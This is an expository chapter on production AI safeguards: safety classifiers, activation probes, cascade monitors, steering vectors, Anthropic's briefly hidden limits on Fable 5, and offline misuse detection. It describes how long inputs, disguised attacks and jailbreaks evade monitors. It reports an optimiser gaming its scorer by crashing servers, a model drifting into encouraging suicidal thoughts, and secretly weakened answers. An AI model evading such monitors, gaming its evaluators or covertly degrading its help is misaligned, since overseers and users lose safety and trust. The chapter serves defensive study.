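Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the repair, which followed the same steps as building a classifier from scratch. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside Anthropic to comment. It then generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked it. In Anthropic's tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

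Raising the threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have let more dangerous requests through. Rewriting the rules can do better, because the classifier learns to separate cases it previously treated alike, such as a patient asking about an infection and somebody trying to modify a virus. Outsiders can't easily tell how far Anthropic achieved this. The 85% figure shows only that the filter became less intrusive. The company says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but that doesn't tell us how often it misses such requests.

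The remaining restrictions mainly affect professionals. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Better rules may not solve this, because the same work can serve both helpful and harmful purposes. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

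For these users, Anthropic relies on checking who they are. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with filters that allow more biology. This could help established laboratories a great deal, but Anthropic must judge people's credentials and intentions, and an impostor who passes the check then faces weaker filters.

Anthropic kept the split between public and restricted versions in its next releases. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Fable 5.1 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

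## Reading internal activations in production: the Gemini probes

In Anthropic's 2026 safeguards, a probe does the first check, which takes the least compute. Google has also built probes for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, designed and tested them.

### From activations to a score

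As a language model reads text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of activations. Call one such list h. A linear probe consists of a list w of the same length and one extra number b, and it computes:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The term w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its matching entry in w. The function σ converts w·h + b to a score between 0 and 1, which can serve as an estimate of the probability that the text is harmful. For example, with just three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.5, −1) and b = 0.4, w·h + b is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 1, and the score is σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Large models have thousands of activations per token in each layer.

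To train a probe, engineers run the model on labelled examples, save the activations, and adjust w and b until harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. The model's own weights don't change. A text has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for combining their activations. The simplest is to average w·h over all the tokens, then add b and apply σ.

Reusing the model's activations saves a great deal of computation. A second language model would have to process the whole text again, using roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or 20 billion per token for a model with 10 billion weights. If each token has 4,000 activations, a linear probe needs about 8,000 operations per token. The Gemini probes first pass the activations through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units, which would bring the total to about 820,000, or about 1/24,000 of what the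 second model would need. These sizes are illustrative, but Kramár and colleagues also put the saving at more than 10,000-fold.

### The cyberattack test

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they look very much like defensive security work and somewhat like ordinary programming. The probes read only what users sent, not the model's answers.

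The training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. They then tested it on kinds of text that differed from the training data, including very long inputs.

Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, so an attacker can hide a malicious request in a very long input. To imitate this, the researchers added code from public repositories to short requests, producing inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They placed the malicious request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Real attackers may hide requests in other ways, so the results are only a rough guide to how the probes would perform against real attacks.

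### Why long inputs defeated the simple probes

The probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs. Suppose a malicious request has 50 tokens that each score 5 before σ, while every other token scores −1. The request alone averages 5, but in an input of 900,000 tokens the average is −0.9997, close to the −1 that harmless code would get.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in the average. It has several "heads", each with its own weighting. Learned weighting helped on short texts, but the probe still missed 88% of the long attacks, presumably because hundreds of thousands of small weights on irrelevant tokens add up.

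Taking the highest-scoring token instead prevents dilution, but it causes false alarms. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of a falsely high score, a 1,000-token prompt would have a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a 900,000-token prompt would have about a 59% chance. When the researchers switched one attention probe to this rule, it caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the harmless long inputs.

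The design they selected for further tests slides a window of ten tokens along the text, takes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and uses the highest average as its score. This is a compromise that reduces the influence of a single odd token but still lets a short malicious passage produce a high score.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
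| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest token for each head | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention in ten-token windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The last row shows that the ordinary attention probe could handle long inputs if it was trained on them. But the activations for such inputs do not fit in the chips' memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times more expensive. The window design got similar results when trained only on short examples.

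The researchers also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the best versions. Its final design did about as well as the probe with ten-token windows. AlphaEvolve needed close supervision. In a related search for jailbreaks, the scoring counted a missing answer as a success, so AlphaEvolve found prompts that were long enough to crash the servers.

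### Against a prompted language model

The obvious alternative to a probe is to ask a language model whether each user's message is an attack. Kramár and colleagues compared their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash used this way.

| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
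| Attacks in long inputs missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe was better at some tasks and much worse at others. To rank the monitors, the researchers combined the error rates into a weighted average, in which flagging ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as missing an attack and 25 times as much as flagging a harmless security question. On this measure, Flash had an error of 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. Another variant of the probe had an error of 2.50%, which beat only Flash Lite, the weakest of the three language models they tried, although Kramár and colleagues write that this variant outperformed all of them.

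Whether the probe or Flash ranks higher depends on how errors are weighted. Under an earlier scheme, which counted missed attacks one-fifth as heavily, the selected probe's error was 0.88% and Flash's was 1.32%. The researchers abandoned that scheme because it favoured thresholds that let too many attacks through; under it, the probe missed about 70% of attacks rewritten as stories. A monitor that performs anywhere near as well as Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost is useful, but the probe is not equivalent to Flash.

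Neither the probe nor Flash would be reliable enough alone at the earlier example's base rate of 1 in 10,000. If both performed as they did on short texts, about 1% of the probe's flags and about 3% of Flash's would be correct.

### Two-stage monitoring

Developers can combine the two kinds of monitor by having a probe screen every conversation and a more expensive model check the ones the probe flags. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10 million conversations a day, this model keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

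| | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 800 | 720 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 99,990 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.8% | 42% |

At one minute per flag, four people could read all the remaining flags in a working day, compared with 210 people for the first stage alone. However, the system misses 280 harmful conversations instead of 200, because the second stage can discard flags but can't recover conversations the first stage missed.

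Each stage that flags a conversation multiplies the odds that it is harmful by c/f, the stage's catch rate divided by its false-positive rate. The odds start at 1 to 9,999. The first stage multiplies them by 80 and the second by 90, which gives odds of 0.72 to 1, or a 42% probability.

This assumes that the two stages err independently, and they probably don't. Both monitors may wrongly flag a harmless question about how a famous break-in worked. In the Gemini tests, Flash flagged 14% of harmless security questions, and such questions probably cause many of a cyberattack probe's false alarms. If the checker kept 14% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 14,000 would remain and only 5% of all flags would be right. The 42% is therefore close to a best case. A developer should measure the second stage on the first stage's actual false alarms, because its results on random traffic will look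 much better.

The average cost per conversation is:

C = C_probe + q × C_checker

Here q is the share of conversations that the probe passes to the checker, about 1% in the example. If the probe costs a ten-thousandth as much as the checker, the whole system costs about 1.02% as much as running the checker on every conversation, and nearly all of that is spent on the checker. Making the probe cheaper would therefore save almost nothing, while halving its false alarms would cut the total cost nearly in half.

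The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested works slightly differently, with two thresholds. A prompt that scores below the lower one passes as harmless, a prompt that scores above the upper one counts as an attack, and only those in between go to the language model. With Flash as the checker, this made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives two different figures for the share of prompts that went to Flash at the most accurate setting, 8% and about 3%. By the formula, that setting would cost about a twelfth or a thirty-third as much as using Flash for everything, if all prompts cost the same to check.

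Sending Flash more prompts than this made the results worse, which suggests the probe was right about some clear cases that Flash got wrong. But the margins of error overlap heavily, so the gain in accuracy is much less certain than the cost saving.

When harm is very rare, accepting the probe's highest scores without a check is risky. If only 0.01% of harmless conversations scored above the upper threshold, the system in the example would still produce about 1,000 wrong verdicts a day, as many as remain after both stages of the other design. Developers can avoid this by sending every high score to the checker, which takes a modest amount of extra compute.

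### From the paper to Gemini 4

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. The paper's error rates come from prepared test sets, so they don't measure how often the deployed probes flag real users or how many of those flags are correct. Anthropic's trial on a month of live Claude traffic is stronger evidence that a probe can work at production scale.

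Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes its protections. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that three layers work against jailbreaks in real time. One analyses the request and the surrounding conversation, another uses "internal components" to detect inputs that only seem harmless, and the third follows the model's reasoning and can end a conversation that becomes dangerous.

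Punto Informatico does not identify the internal components, but they may well be probes, which are well suited to catching requests whose wording looks innocent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses safeguards that act during use separately from post-launch monitoring and action against accounts. A probe could be used for both, by stopping a request immediately or by adding to the evidence against an account that keeps sending suspicious requests.

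### What a probe can and cannot detect

A probe detects a pattern in the activations that correlated with harmful examples in its training data. That pattern may be close to harmful intent or to something that usually accompanies it, such as security jargon. The selected probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary prompts, so its score probably depends partly on the topic. The gap was even wider for Flash, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the subject rather than from using activations.

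Patterns that a probe learns in training may not hold on other kinds of input, as the long inputs showed. Kramár and colleagues also tried their designs on 12 other classification tasks with an open-weight model, Gemma 2 9B, using test texts similar to the training texts. The ordinary attention probe did as well as any other design on these tasks, so a developer who tested only on similar texts would not have learned that it missed most of the long attacks.

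Attackers will also look for unfamiliar inputs on purpose. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. When they had a language model disguise attack requests, improving its instructions raised the rate of successful jailbreaks from 20% to 26% per attempt. They counted an attempt as successful only if it got past the monitor and the answer was at least as harmful as one from a Gemini model without safety training. Starting over each time worked better than refining a failed attempt with feedback, so repeated attempts may matter more to an attacker than skill.

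Updating the model can also stop a probe from working. The entries in w refer to particular positions in the list of activations, and fine-tuning can change what the numbers in those positions represent. An old probe might still work well enough after a small update, but the developer has to test it to find out. A new model may even have lists of a different length, and then the old probe cannot run at all. Retraining on a few thousand short examples takes little work. Repeating the tests on long inputs and jailbreaks, and setting the thresholds again, takes more, and a developer that updates its model every few weeks would have to do it each time. A monitor that reads text can stay in place when the model changes, although its accuracy may drift as well.

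Apart from cost, the best reason to accept this extra work is that activations can carry information that the text does not show. The probes that separated test prompts from real conversations are one example, and encrypted requests are another. Kramár and colleagues cite Youstra and colleagues, who found that probes defended better than language models against attacks written in cipher. A model that can decode such a message has to represent its meaning somewhere in order to answer, even if a monitor reading the text cannot decode it.

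The Gemini study was not designed to test this advantage. Experts labelled many of its attacks as harmful by reading them, so the text already contained the information a monitor needed. The study does support the case for probes on speed and cost. A probe on the input can score a request as soon as the model has read it, before the model starts to answer. The attention probes can also update their scores token by token without reprocessing earlier text, though the study did not test whether they could catch an answer partway through.

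A probe also doesn't explain its high scores. A prompted language model can write down its reasons, though they may be unreliable, but someone investigating a probe's flag has to go back to the conversation. This is another reason to use a probe as the first stage and leave decisions about blocking users to slower methods.

### Serving software for interpretability tools

Adding a probe to a busy service is also an engineering problem, because popular research tools for inspecting activations can slow the service down. Serving software gets much of its speed by recording the sequence of operations that the graphics chips perform and replaying it without waiting for the main processor. The research tools break up this sequence, so the main processor has to start each operation separately.

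*ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a prototype that avoids this. A developer writes a short description of which layer a tool should read, what it should calculate and when it should run. ORIGAMI then builds the tool into the recorded sequence before the service starts. It extends vLLM, a widely used serving program, and supports tools that change activations as well as tools that only read them.

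Across nine tools and four open-weight models, speed fell by about 1.8% on average. One of the smallest slowdowns came from a probe for made-up facts, which reads a single layer. In a direct comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, changing one layer's activations increased the time between tokens by 1.2% with ORIGAMI, compared with 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, both research tools. These tests measured speed and give little evidence of how well the tools detect anything.

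ORIGAMI can also apply different tools to different users' requests in the same batch, and switch a tool off for everyone in microseconds. Without ORIGAMI, Blum and colleagues had to restart the service, which took 28 seconds for a small model and 60 for a larger one. Six tools running together reduced throughput by 9.7%, and switching them all off restored full speed. An operator could therefore keep extra monitors installed and activate them when a new kind of attack appears.

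Some interpretability tools need much more compute and memory than probes. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, many of which people can interpret, and it has large tables of weights of its own. Running one on each of five layers increased the time between tokens by 13.5% to 42.8%, depending on the model. In another test, five of them took up 11.5 gigabytes on each chip, memory that would otherwise have held users' conversations. When ORIGAMI switched them off and released the memory, the service could handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

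The prototype is not ready for a public service. It does not strictly separate the memory of different tools, so a faulty tool could interfere with another. Engineers also have to connect the prototype by hand to each new model architecture. When requests begin with the same text and the server reuses its cached processing of that text, the prototype cannot apply different tools to them. This is a serious restriction for a chatbot, because every conversation begins with the same system prompt.

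## Altering internal activations at run time: steering vectors

Software that reads a model's activations can also change them by adding a steering vector (a fixed list of numbers) at one or more layers while the model generates text. Most published research on steering uses open-weight models, but in June 2026 Anthropic listed steering vectors among the methods used to enforce a hidden limit on Claude Fable 5.

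### Finding a direction and adding it

To find a steering vector, engineers collect texts that differ in the behaviour they want to change, such as flattering and frank answers to the same questions. They run the model on these texts, save the activations at one layer, and average each group separately. The vector v is the difference between the two averages. While the model writes, the software replaces each token's activations h at that layer with:

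h' = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it.

Suppose a layer has only two activations per token. Two flattering answers have activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average (5, 6). Two frank answers have activations (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The steering vector is v = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4). If a new answer begins with activations h = (6, 5) and the developer sets α = −0.5, the software changes h to h + αv = (6, 5) − (1.5, 2) = (4.5, 3).

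The projection of h onto v measures how far h lies along v. It equals h·v divided by the length of v, which is 5 here. The projection is 7.8 for the flattering average and 2.8 for the frank average. Steering moves the new answer's projection from 7.6 to 5.1, about halfway between the two averages, and α = −1 would move it to 2.6.

In *AI Steerability 360*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) used this method to make Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model, less sycophantic. A user described herself as a researcher with strong views on language technology, then asked whether the model agreed with a claim. The unsteered model chose "(A) Agree", in line with her views. With α = −10 at layer 15, it replied that it had no personal opinions and that there was no global consensus. They call this reply more balanced, but it also avoided the question.

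Anthropic's persona vectors method (2025) automates the search for contrasting examples and, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), needs only a plain-language description of a trait. Developers can use the resulting vector to suppress the trait, or to monitor it by checking how strongly the activations point in the vector's direction. This could help after fine-tuning has introduced an unwanted trait. For example, OpenAI could have tried subtracting a sycophancy vector from GPT-4o's activations in April 2025 while it prepared the rollback.

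### Steering only when something is wrong

Adding the same vector to every token also changes answers that needed no correction. In the example, α = −1 would move a frank answer from (2, 2) to (−1, −2), which has a projection of −2.2, far below either frank example. The model may write badly with such activations, because it rarely or never produces them by itself.

Conditional steering adds a gate g, which is 1 when a monitor detects a problem and 0 otherwise:

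h' = h + gαv

The monitor could be a probe or a safety classifier. The gate spares most conversations from steering, but it depends on the monitor's accuracy. With the monitor in the earlier base-rate example, more than 99% of the steered conversations would be harmless.

Activation capping avoids the separate monitor by acting only when the projection leaves its normal range. Let u be v divided by its length, so u = (0.6, 0.8) in the example. To keep the projection at or below a ceiling c, the software computes:

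h' = h − max(0, h·u − c) u

With c = 4, the projection of the answer at (6, 5) exceeds the ceiling by 3.6, so the software moves the answer to (3.84, 2.12), where the projection is exactly 4. The frank answer at (2, 2) is below the ceiling, so it does not move.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used capping to keep models in their usual role as a helpful assistant. They had three open-weight models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. Each character answered 240 questions under five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. Another model checked whether each answer stayed in character. The axis is the average activation for the model's normal answers minus the average activation for the characters it fully adopted.

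Models drifted away from the assistant end of this axis in some conversations, especially when users made emotional disclosures or asked about the model's own workings. Coding and practical questions kept them close to it. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in distress, drifted from its usual role, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping lessened this behavior. Lu and colleagues report that it reduced harmful or bizarre answers without degrading the models' abilities.

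Because the axis points towards the assistant, this cap sets a minimum for the projection. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) report in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* that Lu and colleagues chose the 25th percentile of the projections in their calibration data, which gave the best balance between safety and ability. Lu and colleagues applied the cap at eight layers of Qwen3-32B.

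Yoo and colleagues found that this English-based floor does not suit other languages. They repeated the procedure in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B and measured where the model's normal answers lay. Only the English average was above the floor, so capping would alter the model's ordinary state in the other 30 languages, and would alter it most in those with little text on the web.

They did not test how this would affect the answers. It might make them safer, since it moves the model towards its assistant role, or clumsier. A developer with users around the world would need to set and test a floor for each language.

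Yoo and colleagues also tested ordinary steering against a jailbreak instruction to play a harmful character, which they paired with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Steering towards the assistant end cut the share of clearly helpful answers from 51% to 23%, while steering the other way raised it to 58%. Even with the reduction, the model gave useful help with too many harmful requests for steering to replace a filter.

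### What steering breaks

Researchers have known for some time that steering can damage a model's other abilities. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) cites *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland et al., 2024) on this point.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared how well steering, prompting and fine-tuning get a model to work a given concept into its answers, using 500 concepts. Simple baselines beat steering with features from sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are interpretability tools that take a lot of computation to train, so the result was disappointing for anyone hoping to correct models with them.

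AxBench combines three scores, each from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, answering the question and writing fluently. It takes their harmonic mean:

Overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. This penalises steering that turns the answer into nonsense, but it can miss other damage, such as worse arithmetic or weaker resistance to jailbreaks.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two small Gemma 2 models, using 15 measures that include mathematics, knowledge, social bias, truthfulness and jailbreaks. For each concept, they generated 72 pairs of answers, with the concept present in one answer and absent from the other. Where a method's strength could be adjusted, they tested several settings.

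On both models, any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects overall. Stronger steering generally did more damage. Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, but steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the improvement, which suggests that the vectors encoded other concepts besides the intended one.

The table shows part of the comparison on the smaller model. All figures are changes on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column averages results in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

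| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of fluency in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Small fine-tuned add-on (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Learned direction with variable strength (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

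The simple difference between averages did worst, producing a third of the prompt's gain and damaging fluency far more. A-PSR, which learns its direction through training and adjusts the strength for each token, expressed the concepts most strongly, but its answers often strayed from the question.

These results favour trying a prompt first, though they come from small, older models. Yang and colleagues also asked models to bring a concept into their answers, which is easy to achieve with a prompt. After release, a developer more often wants to suppress a behaviour, sometimes while a user is trying to override the developer's instructions. Steering might compare better with prompting in those cases.

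One cause of the side effects is that a vector changes many activations at once, and only some of those changes help. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tested this with yes-or-no questions on Llama 2 7B. The unsteered model answered 70.5% correctly. Steering all 128 activations in one part of a layer raised this to as much as 73.7%, but changing a single activation raised it to 74.5%. Other single changes made the model worse. The best activation was chosen from about 32 that Feng and colleagues tried, so some of its small lead may be luck. The variation between activations still suggests that a more selective intervention could do less harm.

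Another problem, according to Kortukov and colleagues, is that a vector made from finished answers mainly reflects behaviour already present in the text, so it is a poor guide to what the model will do next. They stopped models after each sentence of reasoning, generated ten continuations from that point, and counted how many showed the behaviour. Probes trained on these counts predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy.

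The probes can also be used to control the model without changing its activations. The model writes several versions of the next sentence, and the software keeps the one with the best predicted outcome. This caused almost no loss of quality, and for one model it worked on two tests where steering had failed. But it takes more computation because the model writes several sentences for each one the user sees.

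### Compared with prompts and fine-tuning

| | System prompt | Steering vector | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Takes effect as soon as the servers load it | Quick to compute from examples, but needs suitable serving software and careful choice of α | Needs a training run |
| Reversibility | Restore the old text | Stop adding the vector | Restore the old weights |
| Precision | Can state exceptions in words, but the model may misapply them | Allows fine control of strength, but may move several concepts together | Can teach detailed distinctions, if the examples cover them |
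| Harm to other abilities | Lowest overall for a given effect in Yang and colleagues' tests | Often substantial, and greater at higher strengths | Varies with the training data and method |

Steering can be faster than retraining, but the steered model still needs testing on unrelated tasks. Steering is probably best used as a temporary correction when a prompt has failed and a retrained model is not ready. It is also useful when users try to persuade a model to ignore its instructions, because the software adds the vector whatever the user writes.

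Serving software like the ORIGAMI prototype can apply the vector with little compute, and it can treat each user's requests differently. A developer could therefore steer some requests and not others, and the user would see only the resulting answer.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its 319-page system card included a policy of this kind. The system would make Claude less effective, without telling the user, if a request concerned developing frontier language models, such as building the software for large training runs or designing AI chips. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced such silent interventions.

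Anthropic said it would use "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on to a model's weights, which software can attach when needed. The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's published descriptions do not specify which method it used. The revised *System Card* (2026) says only that the original safeguard involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". That could well mean a steering vector or an add-on, but prompt modification is also possible, so it is uncertain whether any Fable 5 user ever received a steered answer.

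The revised card describes repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress that early prototypes caused in Mythos 5, which has the same weights. According to Anthropic, the version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

Anthropic gave separate reasons for limiting this work and for hiding the limit. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also affect people willing to break them.

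Anthropic kept the safeguards secret because people can probe visible ones. An attacker who sees a notice knows that a request was caught and can reword it until the notice disappears, so a visible filter has to block a wider range of requests. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said that hidden safeguards could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

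### The objections and the reversal

Researchers objected within hours. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters, even sensitive ones, but argued that the company was now misleading its users. Lambert asked why it did not send AI research requests to a weaker model, as it did with biology requests, and suspected that the policy served Anthropic's competitive position.

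Goldman (2026) reports other criticism in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the limits would also hold back the AI side of medical research.

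Anthropic backed down the next day. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and the company apologised. By 11 June it had revised the system card. Flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, as in the other restricted fields. Developers using the API would receive a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback.

The company warned that the visible version would produce more false positives while it improved the classifiers. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

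### Whether a developer should hide an intervention

The argument about probing is sound, because attackers learn faster when a system tells them immediately whether they have succeeded, as participants in Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak demo did. A hidden limit can also affect fewer innocent users. If making the limit visible meant flagging ten times as many requests, 0.3% of traffic would go to a weaker model instead of 0.03%.

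Mowshowitz thinks even this tenfold increase would do less harm than secrecy, because many people who never trigger a hidden limit will still suspect that they have. Suppose Fable 5 gives weak answers to 5% of requests by accident, and Anthropic deliberately weakens another 0.03%. Only about 0.6% of all weak answers would be deliberate. But the limit targets work on training software, so for somebody who builds it, most weak answers might be deliberate.

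Secrecy also makes the safeguard harder to correct. Users who see a fallback can report a mistake, as Anthropic asked them to. If the limit is hidden, they may blame their own prompt or spend hours looking for a fault in their code. Detailed user reports had helped Anthropic find the causes of Claude's earlier quality problems, and a hidden limit would make such reports much less useful.

A weakened answer can also do more damage than a refusal. After a refusal, the user knows to look elsewhere, but a user who gets deliberately poor code that looks like the model's best effort may build on it.

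Mowshowitz points out that every AI company already restricts some answers in ways users cannot see, often through training. But ordinary training produces one model that outsiders can test, while a limit that applies only to selected requests could make the model worse at a particular person's job without changing its public benchmark scores. Anthropic disclosed the policy, which is better than complete secrecy, but a general warning in a long document does not tell users when the policy affects them.

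Users had the stronger claim in this case. Anthropic was unsure how serious the risk was, and it already had a visible alternative that withheld Fable 5's abilities from flagged requests. The case for secrecy would be stronger if one successful request could lead to mass deaths, but even then refusing outright would usually be safer than giving a weakened answer, which might still help an attacker. A developer can keep its detection methods and thresholds secret and still tell users when it has limited an answer.

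## Finding misuse across millions of conversations: Claude's self-assessment

The filters that block requests in real time mostly check one conversation at a time. Some misuse looks harmless in a single conversation. One request for a blog post about car insurance is ordinary, but thousands of them from a group of new accounts probably come from a spam operation. To notice this, a developer has to keep some record of conversations and compare them afterward.

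### Misuse that shows up late

The most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Stolen login credentials are also hard to detect from single requests. A thief using a company's account may make requests that would be fine from anyone else, so the theft can be detected only by comparing them with the company's usual traffic.

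Detecting misuse a day late could still prevent harm if the misuse takes weeks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that someone with only basic scientific training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon with a model's help.

One offline method summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries to find concerning accounts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls this hierarchical summarisation and gives automated influence operations as an example of what it can reveal. But the method works best when the developer already knows roughly what to look for.

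### Clio: grouping conversations by topic

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described an Anthropic system for finding patterns that nobody had thought to look for. Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations") turns a large sample of conversations into a map of topics, without requiring staff to read the conversations. It works in five steps:

1. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, usually the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private information.
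2. Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings, and groups the embeddings into clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes every cluster that still reveals something private. Analysts can then browse the rest, from broad categories down to narrow ones.

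The second step groups the embeddings using k-means, a standard method. It starts with k centres, then assigns each embedding to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its members, repeating these two steps until the groups stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance Σ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖², where xᵢ is an embedding and μᵢ is the centre of its cluster.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so covering 10 million a day would have cost about $4,900 a day at 2024 prices.

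With Clio, Anthropic found and banned a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. The misuse was not visible in any single conversation. Clio also showed where existing safety classifiers flagged too much or too little.

The privacy protection is good but not guaranteed. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters, using a definition broad enough to include facts about a 15-person business. They say formal guarantees are difficult to apply to free text. An audit of ordinary traffic gives little evidence about deliberate attempts to extract private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies such attacks on this kind of system.

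One of the protections also limits what Clio can find. Clio discards clusters that come from only a few accounts, so it would probably miss one person planning a unique crime.

### How Claude assesses its own conversations

Anthropic has used another method since June 2026, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, made public in October. After each of Claude's responses, the software adds a short instruction asking the model to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports:

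- whether the user made a potentially harmful request, such as one that may break Anthropic's usage policy
- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it, as a priority score
- whether Claude refused
- what led to the assessment, in one sentence

Users do not see this exchange, and the software leaves it out of the rest of the conversation, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

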